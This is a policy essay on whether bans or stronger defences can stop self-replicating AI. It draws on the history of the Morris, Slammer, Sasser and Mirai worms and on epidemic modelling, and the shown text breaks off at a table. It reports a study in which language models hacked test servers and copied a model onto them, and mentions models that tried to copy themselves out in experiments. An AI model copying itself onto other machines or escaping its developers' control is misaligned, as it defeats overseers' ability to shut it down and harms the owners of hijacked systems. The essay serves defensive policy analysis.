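# Bans or stronger defences: how to stop AI that copies itself

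## The two strategies, and how both began with the Morris worm

A computer worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, without anyone opening a file. Worms have troubled the internet since 1988, and they have usually carried a fixed list of ways to get in. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) showed that an AI model can work out the way in for itself. The team, at Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had models break into a test server, install a working copy of a model there and repeat the process from the copy. The team gave each server one weakness and no defences, so the result is weak evidence about how such a system would fare against well-kept machines.

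The two broad answers to programs of this kind are prohibition and hardening. Prohibition means forbidding people to make, release or use something, and punishing those who do. Hardening means making systems harder to take over, or quicker to recover, whoever the attacker is. Most countries do some of each, but a ban fails when there is nobody to punish, while hardening fails when people don't install the repairs. The United States tried both in response to the first large internet worm.

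### Some terms

To spread, a worm needs a vulnerability, which is a flaw or bad setting that lets an outsider take over a system. An exploit is the means of using a vulnerability, and a patch is a software update that removes the vulnerability. Owners often install a patch months after it is published. A vulnerability is called a zero-day when attackers use it before a patch exists, and an n-day when they use it after the patch is public. Owners who install updates promptly have little to fear from an n-day. For everyone else, an n-day can be worse than a secret flaw, because the patch shows attackers where the flaw is.

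Newspapers in 1988 called the Morris worm a virus. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) explains that a worm runs independently and passes a complete working version of itself to other machines, while a virus inserts itself into another program and does nothing until somebody runs that program. When an attacker keeps control of the hijacked machines, they form a botnet, a large set of devices that act together.

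A trained AI model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and whoever has them can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves and sell access over the internet. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download and run, outside the maker's control. Running a capable model usually takes graphics processors (GPUs) with more memory than most computers have. An agent is a model joined to software, called a harness, that lets it issue commands and work through a long task without a person approving each step. Replicating AI is an AI system that sets up working copies of itself on other computers, whether or not a person released it to do so.

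### The outbreak of November 1988

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell University. On 2 November 1988 he released a worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to disguise that it came from Cornell. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit judges who decided his appeal described his goal as demonstrating how inadequate security on computer networks was.

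Morris meant the worm to take up little of each machine's time. Before copying itself, it checked whether a copy was already there, but because administrators might fake the answer, it copied itself anyway one time in seven. Morris misjudged how often the check would happen, and copies piled up on the same machines until many of them crashed. He contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message got through too late. Spafford (1989) studied the code and reported in *The Internet Worm* that it had no mechanism for halting the spread, so although prosecutors could punish Morris, neither they nor he could recall the worm.

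The worm got in through easily guessed passwords, flaws in two common programs, and a convenience setting that let computers on a local network trust each other. It could infect only two makes of computer, running one family of the UNIX operating system.

The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, traces that number to an estimate that a tenth of MIT's machines had the worm. Someone then applied the same share to the whole network, although other sites had different shares of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who questioned users around the internet estimated 1,000 to 3,000 infections. The worm's speed is less disputed. The first reports came in at nine in the evening, Eastern time, and by early morning it was on thousands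 of machines.

By five the next morning, a research group at the University of California at Berkeley had published interim steps against the worm, including a first patch. By that night it had posted patches for all the software flaws. Reynolds writes that the worm had disappeared from most computers within 48 to 72 hours of its appearance, and credits university staff, saying companies and government agencies were slower to react.

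Classified government systems escaped the worm because they were on physically separate networks. Many other sites disconnected once they noticed it, which worked in the short run but also cut them off from news of the patch. A warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. GAO heard that some sites were still offline almost a month later.

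The patches did not reach everybody either. More than a month after the outbreak, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied patches for the two flaws. One large vendor told GAO that it sold several kinds of machine, each with several versions of UNIX, so fixing a single flaw took about a dozen patches, and it had to check each one for new holes. It had also lost track of customers without service contracts, and sending a patch to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars. System managers were often researchers doing the job part-time, and some put off updates for fear of new errors.

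An early n-day case followed within weeks. Berkeley had sent out a patch for a flaw in a file-transfer program in October 1988, and in November and December intruders used that flaw at several sites. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one vendor had not yet supplied its patch. At the Mitre Corporation, managers had patched many computers but missed the one the intruders entered. GAO described this as a race between intruders and the managers applying the fix, and people still describe it that way.

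### A conviction and an emergency team

The *New York Times* soon identified Morris, but prosecuting him took longer. GAO noted that no federal statute dealt specifically with viruses or worms, that federal prosecutors had never brought such a case, and that the closest law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, did not define "access". Morris had not been indicted as of 23 March 1989. He was indicted later that year, and a jury found him guilty in 1990, the first conviction under the Act according to Control Engineering's *Throwback Attack*. Instead of sending him to prison, the judge gave him three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, and charged him the costs of his supervision.

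On appeal, Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended to cause harm as well as to gain access. The clause punished anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and thereby causes damage, or stops others using the machine, at a loss of $1,000 or more in a year. The Second Circuit held that "intentionally" applied only to the access, which makes a worm's author responsible for damage he neither wanted nor foresaw. Morris also argued that, as a legitimate user of several machines on the network, he had at most exceeded his authority. The court replied that he had not used the two flawed programs for anything related to their purpose, and that he had built the worm to enter computers where he had no account.

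That reasoning still requires a person who intended the access. According to a University of Illinois lecture, the Act's later clauses on reckless damage and on damage and loss in general also require that someone "intentionally accesses" a computer. Somebody who releases a worm built around an AI model easily fits that description. If a model copied itself onto a stranger's server without being told to, a prosecutor would find it much harder to identify a defendant.

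The institutional response was quicker than the legal one. William Scherlis and Stephen Squires had coordinated the emergency work from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to *Communications of the ACM*, they wrote a memo six days after the outbreak calling for a permanent National Computer Infection Action Team. According to Claims Journal (2015), DARPA's deputy director for research ran into the head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University on 14 November, and the two agreed to start a team in Pittsburgh. DARPA (1988) announced it in December as the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT. Spafford traces the founding to a separate break-in on 29 November, but the memo and the agreement both predate it.

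The CERT Coordination Center began with five people and more than 100 outside specialists on call. It was meant to put experts in touch during an emergency, handle information about vulnerabilities and fixes, and encourage precautions beforehand. It could recommend measures but not order them. DARPA explained in its announcement that the centre would rely on others because computers and networks were too varied for any single organisation to have all the expertise itself. GAO thought the centre was useful but insufficient, and asked for an interagency group to set security policy for the whole internet. The voluntary team was the model that spread, and *Communications of the ACM* later counted 313 such teams in 68 countries.

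### Where each strategy can act

A ban can apply at three points, and the oldest kind targets the person who releases malware. The legal scholar Orin Kerr writes in *Cybercrime's Scope* that the US federal government, all fifty states and dozens of other countries forbid "unauthorized access" to computers, but that no one knows quite what counts as access or when it becomes unauthorized.

The developer of a capable model is a newer target. In 1988 Morris both wrote the worm and released it, but the company that trains an AI model and the person who builds a worm around it will usually be strangers. Proposals aimed at developers would forbid building or publishing models with dangerous abilities. For an open-weight model, the rule has to work before publication, because afterwards anyone can have a copy. Air and colleagues point out that built-in refusals are no substitute, because users can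 remove them with further training.

An early, smaller version of this dispute followed the Morris worm, when some people tried to stop technical descriptions of it from circulating. In a statement that Reynolds reprints, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility called the effort short-sighted, arguing that publishing flaws is an effective way to get them corrected. Spafford thought that restricting such information would not stop a determined attacker and would leave fewer people able to help.

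The third possible target is the seller of an insecure product. In 1989 some people wanted to reward Morris and punish the vendors and operators of the infected machines. Spafford compared punishing them to blaming an arson victim for not building her house of fireproof metal. The comparison fits the operators, many of whom had no means of repairing their systems, but it fits the vendors less well. The worm got into some machines through a testing feature that, by Spafford's own account, many vendors had left switched on. A law against selling products in that state would be a ban that strengthens defences, so it would belong to both strategies.

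Hardening includes patching, which closes holes that somebody has found. It also includes safer defaults, such as shipping risky features switched off, and isolation, which keeps machines away from the open network. Both limit what a worm can reach through holes that nobody has found yet. Microsoft adopted safer defaults in 2004 with Windows XP Service Pack 2, after worms such as Slammer and Sasser.

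Detection means noticing an intrusion early enough to act on it. The Morris worm's traffic looked normal, and administrators noticed it mainly because their machines slowed down. Experts told GAO that a slightly better program could have stayed hidden for weeks. An AI model that copies itself should be easier to spot, because it has to move a lot of data (about 119 gigabytes for the largest model that Air and colleagues had copied). But large transfers are routine in AI work, and the team compares its own 30 to 60 minutes per copy with the median of ten days that a company takes to detect an intrusion.

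Compute access controls check and limit who can rent, buy or use the processors and paid AI services that a model needs to run. They have no counterpart in 1988, when the worm could run on any machine it infected. The largest model in the Palisade test needed two data-centre GPUs, which rent for $5 to $8 an hour. Two smaller models also completed the whole process, each on a single GPU at $1 to $2 an hour, and the team judges them small enough for high-end consumer hardware. Controls on computing power could therefore hinder self-copying, though less with each generation of models.

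### Three kinds of replicating AI

The self-copying AI most like Morris's program is a worm that a person releases. It runs a model on hijacked machines and uses the model to work out how to break into each new one, whereas an ordinary worm carries a fixed list of exploits. Courts can try the person who released it if the police can find him and he lives somewhere that will hand him over. No company can switch the model off, because it runs on hijacked machines.

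A model may spread its own weights with or without instructions to do so. The Palisade test partly resembles an AI worm, since people started it with a written prompt. Air and colleagues treat unprompted copying as a separate threat that faces further obstacles, because a company's strongest model would first have to get its weights out of the company and would then need hardware big enough to run them. Their evidence on whether models would try is mixed. Some models have tried to copy themselves out in experiments that supplied a motive. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had reported no spontaneous attempts by December 2025, although scores on its replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. Patching a server protects it equally well against both kinds of copying, but the threat of prison can deter only people who tell a model to copy itself.

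An agent that runs through accounts at AI companies never holds its own weights. It copies its harness and instructions to another machine, and each copy sends requests to the company's servers through a paid or stolen account. The Claude and GPT models in the Palisade test could not transfer their own weights for this reason, so the researchers had them install an open-weight model instead. An agent that relies on accounts can run on far more machines because it doesn't need GPUs. However, the company can stop it by closing the account, provided that it can tell the agent from a paying customer. Rules against publishing weights do nothing to stop this kind of agent, but checks on customers might help considerably.

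### What to ask of each case

We can compare outbreaks as different as these by asking four questions, which the Morris worm illustrates. The first is whom the rule could reach. In 1988 it could reach one student, who lived in the country whose law he had broken, had talked to others about the worm, and had left early versions of it on Cornell's computers. An attacker abroad who told nobody would have been harder to reach.

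The patches came out while the worm was still spreading, but after it had reached thousands of machines. Morris was sentenced eighteen months later. His sentence could only have helped by deterring others, and one case is not enough to measure that effect.

Patches and better passwords reduced the number of machines open to attack. Disconnecting machines did too, but only while they stayed offline. The trial fixed no security holes, and the file-transfer intrusions showed how many remained.

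Records of what the Morris worm cost are poor. The Second Circuit gave a range of $200 to more than $53,000 for each site, but GAO reports higher estimates from NASA's Ames Research Center ($72,500) and Livermore ($100,000). Guesses at the total run from $100,000 to $96 million. Virus Bulletin's *Morris Sentenced* reports that an inquiry at Cornell dismissed the top figure as self-serving, and that most informed observers accepted $200,000, which looks low when two laboratories alone account for $172,500. Prevention also had costs, in vendors' patches and managers' time. Two MIT analysts, Mark Eichin and Jon Rochlis, suggested that preventing such attacks might cost more than cleaning up after them. That was a reasonable guess about a worm that deleted nothing, but the experts GAO consulted thought that a slightly enhanced version could have erased files on every machine it entered.

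## Slammer, Sasser and Windows XP Service Pack 2

Programmers at Berkeley wrote patches while the Morris worm was still spreading, but Slammer, fourteen years later, spread too fast for that. It began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, estimated that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half-hour and thought the true number was larger.

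Slammer was an n-day attack. It exploited a flaw that a researcher had found in July 2002, and for which Microsoft had published a patch before the flaw became public. The worm carried no destructive code, but its traffic alone overloaded networks. Airlines cancelled flights, and failures hit part of Bank of America's cash machine network and data-entry terminals at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington.

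Over the next two years Microsoft tried both prohibition and stronger defences. It offered rewards for the names of worm authors, which helped German police catch the author of the Sasser worm in May 2004. In August 2004 it released Service Pack 2, a free update that changed the default settings of Windows XP. How much either approach could achieve depended on how fast worms spread.

### The epidemic equation

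Researchers describe the growth of a worm with the same equation that epidemiologists use for infectious disease. Let i be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected. Let b be the number of new victims that one infected machine finds per hour at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine is still clean. Let g be the rate at which defenders clean infected machines or cut them off. Then:

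di/dt = b·i·(1 − i) − g·i

The first term shrinks as i grows, because more of the worm's probes reach machines it has already infected. At the start i is close to zero, so the infected share grows at a rate of b − g, and the worm dies out only if g exceeds b. If b is larger, the infection settles at a share of 1 − g/b. That happens when owners clean their machines without patching them, so the worm can infect them again. Patching permanently removes a machine from the vulnerable group, which lowers b.

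For a worm that probes addresses at random, b is the number of probes each copy sends, multiplied by the number of vulnerable machines and divided by the 4.3 billion possible internet addresses. Defenders can lower b by reducing the number of vulnerable machines, or they can remove infected machines faster. Arresting the worm's author changes neither b nor the removal rate for copies already spreading.

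Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001, gave researchers a rare chance to measure the effect of patching. In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) fitted the equation, without the removal term, to the worm's traffic. They calculated that each infected server found about 1.8 others an hour, so infections doubled roughly every 23 minutes. Moore and colleagues later put the doubling time at 37 minutes. The worm's author had programmed it to stop at midnight on 19 July and start again on 1 August. When it returned with the same code, the rate was about 0.7 an hour. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver concluded that owners had fixed slightly more than half the vulnerable servers in the eleven days between.

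That was fast by the standards of 1988, but it wasn't enough. Each infected machine still infected an average of 0.7 others an hour, so Code Red kept doubling about once an hour.

### Slammer against the equation

*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), the technical report behind their article, gives Slammer's doubling time in its first minute as 8.5 seconds, give or take one second. At that rate, going from one infected machine to 75,000 takes just over sixteen doublings, or about two minutes and twenty seconds. Growth slows near the top of the curve, so the growth equation gives about two and three-quarter minutes for infecting 90% of those machines, compared with the usually quoted figure of ten minutes.

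Most of the gap arose because Slammer's copies competed for bandwidth. Code Red had to wait for a reply from each address it tried, but Slammer fitted into one small message and needed no reply, so each copy sent messages as fast as its connection allowed. Early on, the average infected machine sent about 4,000 a second. At that rate 75,000 machines would have sent 300 million a second, but the total levelled off at about 55 million after three minutes because the copies had filled the links they shared and some networks had collapsed under the load. The equation treats b as constant, but b fell sharply once the worm was widespread.

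The rest of the gap probably comes from measurement. Ten minutes is an upper limit, and the team believed that most machines were infected in the first few. They couldn't time it more exactly because mistakes in the worm's random-number generator hid many copies from their monitors, and because their best monitor failed for a while after two minutes and forty seconds. Their figures are also slightly inconsistent. The technical report says each copy infected about seven machines a minute, which would mean a doubling time of six seconds. It also says that covering 90% of all addresses took a little over ten minutes, but 55 million probes a second, spread evenly, would do so in about three.

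None of this would have helped on the night. For g to exceed b, defenders would have had to remove the average infected machine within about 12 seconds. Many sites began to filter out the worm's traffic within an hour, which Moore and colleagues considered quick, but by then it had reached almost every machine it could. The filters relieved the networks but didn't save any machines. Conditions for filtering were unusually good, because the traffic was easy to recognise and used a channel that few people needed. If the worm had used the channel that carries web pages, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm. Moore and colleagues also pointed out that a worm that stopped probing after ten minutes could have sat unnoticed on 75,000 machines, ready to do damage later.

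Prosecutors had no one to charge. Nobody claimed responsibility for the worm, its code contained no comments or signature, and nobody found the machine where it started. Much of the code came from a published exploit, which supports those who had wanted to keep technical details of the Morris worm private. But the patch was also public, and it protected every owner who had installed it.

An AI worm would probably spread much more slowly. Air and colleagues measured 30 to 60 minutes per copy, so one copy could infect one or two machines an hour at best, about Code Red's pace. Defended networks should slow it further, but a better or smaller model would speed it up.

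### Could the network itself stop a worm?

Automatic defences might work where people are too slow. In *Internet Quarantine*, presented in April 2003, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated how quickly such defences would have to act. They ruled out patching as an emergency measure because most owners had needed sixteen days to fix the Code Red flaw, and thousands still hadn't fixed it after six weeks. They studied containment instead, which means blocking traffic between infected machines and clean ones.

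The simulated worm was modelled on Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and ten probes a second from each infected one. Each scenario was run at least a hundred times and judged by one of its worst outcomes, the 95th percentile, because a few lucky hits early on can make a worm spread much faster than average. A defence counted as fully effective if the worm had infected no more than 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours.

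The team compared two ways to contain a worm. Address blacklisting blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected. It works with ordinary equipment and requires no understanding of the worm, but the list needs constant updating, and a mistake cuts off an uninfected machine. Content filtering blocks any message that contains a known piece of the worm, called its signature. It requires a system that can work out the signature automatically, but a single signature then stops every copy.

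Even if every network took part, blacklisting worked only when the system reacted within 20 minutes of each infection. The equation gives the same limit, because an infected machine making ten probes a second finds a new victim about once every 20 minutes. A faster reaction blocks the average machine before it infects another. Content filtering worked with reaction times of up to two hours.

Faster worms left much less time to respond. At 100 probes a second, keeping infections to 10% required a reaction within 3 minutes with blacklisting or 18 minutes with filtering. At 1,000 probes a second, filtering had to start within two minutes, and Slammer initially averaged four times that rate.

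The team then dropped the assumption that everybody takes part. They mapped 338,652 machines that Code Red had infected onto the networks that made up the internet on the day of the outbreak. With filters at the edge of three-quarters of customer networks and a two-hour reaction time, the worm still reached more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers kept it below 5% of them, because most traffic between other networks passes through those companies.

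But even the top 100 providers could not keep infections below 18% against a worm sending 100 probes a second, however quickly they reacted. Their filters covered 99.7% of the routes between networks, and the worm got through on the remaining 0.3%. The study concluded that containment has to start within minutes and cover nearly every path, and that building such a system would be very hard.

Content filtering also depends on every copy of the worm looking the same. If a worm changed form with each copy, defenders would need a new signature for every infected machine, and then, as Moore and colleagues noted, filtering works no better than blacklisting. An AI worm comes close to this because it varies how it breaks in, although the size of its model file might still make it detectable.

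Seven years later, quarantine by internet providers was still only an idea. Schneier (2010), in *Internet Quarantines*, discussed a proposal by Scott Charney of Microsoft that providers isolate infected home computers, clean and update them, and then reconnect them. Schneier noted that products for private networks already did something similar by refusing full access to computers without current patches.

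### The hunt for Sasser's author

Microsoft created its reward fund on 5 November 2003, with $5 million and the backing of the FBI, the Secret Service and Interpol. The U.S. Secret Service's *Microsoft Announces Anti-Virus Reward Program* (2003) listed the first two rewards, $250,000 each for information leading to the arrest and conviction of whoever released the original MSBlast worm and the Sobig virus. Residents of any country could claim them, which partly addressed the problem of malware authors living abroad.

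Sasser appeared on 1 May 2004 and made Windows computers restart repeatedly. DW's *Sasser Worm Maker Gets Light Sentence* (2005) says it hit as many as 18 million computers in less than a week. Delta cancelled several flights, and Finland's third-largest bank shut all 130 of its branches to keep the worm out. Microsoft released a free removal tool within 48 hours, but the worm continued to spread.

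German police made an arrest within seven days of the worm's launch. According to Microsoft (2004), several people in Germany who knew about the reward fund approached its investigators, offered information about the author and asked whether they could have a reward. The company and the police then checked this information with technical analysis. Police found the author because he, like Morris in 1988, had acquaintances who knew what he had done. Either no one else knew who wrote Slammer, or those who knew did not come forward.

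Sven Jaschan, who wrote Sasser, confessed on the first day of his trial. The court treated him as a minor because he had written the worm at 17, and in July 2005 it gave him a suspended sentence of 21 months, plus 30 hours of community service. An adult could have faced five years in prison, according to Pinsent Masons' *Sasser worm author avoids prison*. By the time of the trial he had a job at a German computer security firm. Prosecutors could document only about 130,000 euros of damage, because many companies were reluctant to admit to holes in their security. Microsoft paid a reward worth 209,000 euros for the conviction.

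On the day it announced the arrest, Microsoft warned customers that code like Sasser rarely disappears from the internet after its author is caught, and that they still needed to clean and update their machines.

The arrest may well have prevented later worms, though. German authorities alleged that Jaschan was also behind all 28 versions of Netsky, a worm that first appeared on 16 February. With the four versions of Sasser, that is a new version every two and a half days on average for nearly twelve weeks. When a few people write a large share of the malware in circulation, as seems to have been true that spring, catching one of them helps a lot.

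The effect on other worm writers is harder to see. InformationWeek's *Sasser Arrest Made; Microsoft Cites Informants' Role* reported that Pete Lindstrom, an analyst at Spire Security, expected the money to deter future attacks. But in September 2004, *Sasser creator hangs on conviction* (Kramarenko, 2004) counted no arrests in the three other cases with a $250,000 bounty, the original MSBlast, Sobig and MyDoom. The Sasser payment, shared by two informants, was the first the fund had made, according to iTnews' *Microsoft rewards Sasser informants*, published twenty months after the launch. By then, InformationWeek's *Informants Reap Rewards For Sasser Conviction* observed, amateurs were giving way to professional criminals, who would be harder to catch. A teenager who boasts to friends is a much easier target for a bounty.

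### A firewall that was on from the start

A firewall blocks network traffic that breaks its rules. Windows XP already had one, but it was off by default, and most owners had no reason to know it existed. No law required the changes in Service Pack 2 (SP2), which switched the firewall on by default so that an ordinary PC no longer responded to uninvited connections. Like other safer defaults, this also protected against flaws that nobody had found yet, as long as the worm arrived through an uninvited connection. SP2 also strengthened the firewall and turned on automatic updates, according to HITB's *Windows 15 times more resilient with XP SP2* (2005), a report on a security conference's news site. Another change made Windows warn users before web pages ran certain kinds of program.

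US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, recommended Service Pack 2 in *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004), but warned that it might negatively affect some programs and Windows functions and told people to back up their data first. Microsoft had delayed several products to train more than 18,000 developers in writing safer code.

Owners still had to install SP2, and they did so slowly compared with the speed at which worms spread. Microsoft distributed 106 million copies in two months and 218 million by July 2005, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows XP SP2 Distributions Pass 200 Million* (2005). The research firm IDC estimated that 371 million copies of Windows XP were in use, which puts coverage at about 59%. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows XP SP2 Penetration Hits 60 Percent* (2005) put the real figure higher, since a company could download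 the update once and install it on thousands of machines. Uptake varied by country. eWeek's *Microsoft: XP SP2 Adoption Lags Overseas* reported an installation rate of about 75% for Japan, Germany and France, and quoted a Microsoft manager who found the overall level disappointing.

In the equation, a worm's speed depends on how many open machines remain, so protecting 59% of vulnerable machines slows it to about 41% of its former speed. That would lengthen Slammer's doubling time from 8.5 seconds to about 21. To give defenders the 20 minutes that blacklisting requires, owners would have had to protect 99 of every 100 vulnerable machines. Partial coverage mostly helped the people who had it, because everyone else remained exposed to a worm that was only somewhat slower.

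### How much safer was Service Pack 2?

Microsoft's first estimate came in May 2005, when Jason Garms, who led its anti-malware product team, told a conference in Australia that computers running the original Windows XP or its first service pack were 15 times more likely than SP2 machines to carry some of the most dangerous malware. In July another Microsoft executive gave a range of 13 to 15 times. Both figures came from internal analysis by Microsoft, which sold Windows, and covered only selected malware.

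Better numbers came from the Malicious Software Removal Tool, a free program that Microsoft launched in January 2005. It ran monthly on computers with automatic updates, and by March 2006 it had run on at least 270 million computers and cleaned 5.7 million of them. CRN's *Backdoors, Bots Biggest Threats To Windows* (2006) reported the results by version of Windows. SP2 machines made up 89% of those cleaned, but only because the tool ran mostly on SP2. After Microsoft adjusted for the number of runs on each version, SP2's share fell to 3%, while the original XP and Service Pack 1 together accounted for 63%. On average, the older versions were therefore about ten times as likely as SP2 to need cleaning.

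Later data suggest a smaller advantage for SP2. *The Microsoft Security Intelligence Report*, by Rains, covered the first half of 2007 and included Windows Vista. The tool cleaned 60% fewer computers with Vista than with SP2, and removed 91.5% less malware from Vista than from XP with no service pack. If both figures are adjusted for the number of runs, XP with no service pack was a little under five times as infected as SP2. By then, more malware relied on tricking users into installing it, which a firewall does little to prevent.

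These numbers compare versions of Windows over the same months. They don't compare the same computers before and after SP2 came out in August 2004, because the tool didn't exist until five months later. People who installed SP2 also differed from those who didn't. Matt Braverman, the Microsoft manager who wrote the 2006 report, said he couldn't claim that SP2 was the only reason for its low numbers. Its users had also been pushed harder to turn on automatic updates, and were perhaps less likely to open risky attachments or visit dangerous sites.

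### Did the defaults end the big outbreaks?

Home routers, which let several computers share one connection, became common in the same years as the Windows firewall. A typical router discards incoming traffic that no computer behind it has requested, so it protects an old version of Windows about as well as a new one. Routers as well as the firewall may therefore have contributed to any general decline in outbreaks of worms like Sasser. They are a poor explanation for the gap between SP2 and older versions in the same months, unless people who installed SP2 were also much more likely to own a router. The published figures don't record who had one.

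Filtering by internet providers has the same limitation as an explanation, since it too would protect old and new versions alike. It also leaves computers exposed to infected machines inside their own network, which a firewall on each computer avoids. Staniford and colleagues described how Nimda, a worm of September 2001, spread widely inside organisations whose firewalls guarded only the outer edge of the network, because one infected machine inside could reach the rest. With SP2, each PC had its own firewall, though its owner or employer could make exceptions.

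The strongest rival explanation is that criminals stopped wanting large, noisy outbreaks. Criminals who rent out hijacked computers gain nothing by crashing them, as Sasser did, or by overloading the network, as Slammer did. According to eWeek's *Microsoft: Trojan Threat Significant, Rootkits Drop* (2006), Microsoft found more than 43,000 new variants of bots and other backdoor programs in the first half of 2006, and these programs controlled millions of Windows machines in botnets run for profit. Such programs could have replaced Sasser even if every PC had stayed as open to attack as before.

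The change in criminals' tactics explains the silence better than it explains the infection rates. Of the computers that the removal tool cleaned up to March 2006, 62% had a backdoor program, and most of these programs were bots. But if criminals had only become quieter while computers stayed equally open, SP2 machines should have been infected about as often as the rest, and they were not. The defaults may even have caused some of the change in tactics, because a criminal who can't connect to a PC directly has good reason to persuade its owner to let him in. Microsoft's *Windows Malicious Software Removal Tool* (2006) reports that 35% of the cleaned computers had worms that travelled by email, file sharing or instant messaging, which Microsoft counted as social engineering, meaning attacks that work by fooling people.

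The evidence supports a large protective effect for SP2, between five and fifteen times on Microsoft's own figures, though an unknown part of it is due to more careful users. Infections in general did not go away. The removal tool found malware on one in 311 computers up to March 2006 and on one in 216 in the first half of 2007, although Microsoft had been adding to the list of programs it looked for. Network worms also came back, with Conficker in 2008 and WannaCry in 2017 both spreading between Windows machines. SP2 could not protect equipment that didn't run Windows, such as the home routers and cameras that later botnets took over.

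## Mirai, Kimwolf and devices that are rarely patched

Service Pack 2 helped because Microsoft kept writing updates for Windows XP and could reach most of the people who used it. Makers of cheap cameras, video recorders and home routers often have no good way to deliver an update. They seldom know who bought a device, and it may have no screen to show a warning. Since 2016 criminals have built very large botnets from these devices and used them for denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines send a target so much traffic that it stops working.

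The best known of these botnets, Mirai, began spreading on 1 August 2016. Each infected device probed random internet addresses and tried factory-set usernames and passwords from a list of 62. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, covers seven months of probes that reached a block of 4.7 million addresses. Home equipment often changes address, so the researchers counted the devices active at the start of each hour. They recorded 55.4 million addresses in all, but never more than about 600,000 infected devices at once.

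Mirai infected 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours. At first it doubled about every 75 minutes, half as fast as Code Red. It levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September, peaked at the end of November and shrank to about 100,000 by late February 2017. Restarting an infected camera removed the malware but left the old password in place, so the next probe could infect it again. The epidemic equation predicts a steady level of infection when cleaned devices can be reinfected.

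On 21 September 2016 Mirai used these weak devices to send 623 gigabits a second at the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs, about twice the largest attack that any victim had publicly disclosed. On 21 October a Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, a company that many websites paid to translate their names into internet addresses, and people had trouble reaching Amazon, GitHub, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter. Dyn gave the researchers a list of 107,000 attacking addresses, 71% of which they had seen spreading Mirai. They think the attacker was probably targeting gaming services such as Sony's PlayStation network, which relied on Dyn, and disrupted the other sites by accident.

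### Repairs that didn't depend on owners

The November peak came from a new variant that used a flaw in home routers and caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom, the German phone company. Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers remotely soon after the attack. By 10 December, the European networks that had suddenly joined the ten worst affected were no longer among them. However, the flaw was in the remote-management system itself, so the malware had entered through the same system that delivered the patches.

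Other network operators seem to have acted too. Between September and February, the number of infected devices fell by 98.5% at Telefónica Colombia, 90% at VNPT in Vietnam and 80% at Claro in Latin America. Those three companies account for about 30% of the total decrease. Antonakakis and colleagues inferred that some operators had acted against Mirai but did not know which ones. Ten networks had 44% of the infections, so a few companies could take measures that hundreds of thousands of camera owners would not. Most of the decline came before the police had arrested anyone, and ten months before Mirai's creators pleaded guilty.

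### The guilty pleas and the source code

Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, all aged 20 or 21, pleaded guilty in December 2017 to conspiracy under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law used against Morris. Their part in the original Mirai ended in autumn 2016, when Jha posted its source code on a criminal forum, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*. He apparently did this because he feared arrest and wanted an excuse for having a copy, according to Collier, Thomas and colleagues in *Booting the Booters*. If so, the threat of prosecution helped put Mirai into other people's hands.

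The attack on Dyn came three weeks after the release of Mirai's source code. Antonakakis and colleagues traced it to a group of control servers that shared nothing with those of the original botnet. They found 33 separate groups, though they couldn't be sure that each had a different operator. Some operators added passwords to the list that the malware tried, and others added new ways to break into devices.

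From December 2016 to February 2017, Mirai authors Jha and Norman infected more than 100,000 further devices, mostly home routers in the United States, and used them for advertising fraud. A journalist identified one of Mirai's authors in January 2017, while this second botnet was still growing.

In September 2018 a judge sentenced each of the three men to five years of probation and 2,500 hours of community service, and ordered each to pay $127,000 in restitution. *Hackers’ Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Alaska) credits them with substantial help in other cybercrime investigations, which their sentences required them to continue. But the prosecution couldn't withdraw the code. In August 2026, *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) reported a new botnet built on Mirai that uses hijacked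 devices to relay other people's traffic.

### Measuring whether police action deters

The market for denial-of-service attacks is a better test than three convictions of whether the law deters other people, because researchers can count attacks week by week. Websites known as booters sell these attacks by subscription, typically for $10 to $20 a month, and many of their customers want to knock other players out of online games.

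Collier and colleagues (2019) used two sets of data. One covered five years and came from decoy servers that attackers unwittingly used to bounce traffic at their victims. For the other, the team made weekly records, from November 2017, of the running total of attacks that booters display on their own websites. The sellers could have invented those totals, but several statistical tests found no sign of faking, and the numbers dropped in the same weeks as the decoy data.

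The team then modelled how many attacks to expect each week from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the rising trend, the time of year and Easter school holidays. The team found five periods when attacks fell well below the expected level. Each followed a police action, a court case or the closure of a marketplace.

| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
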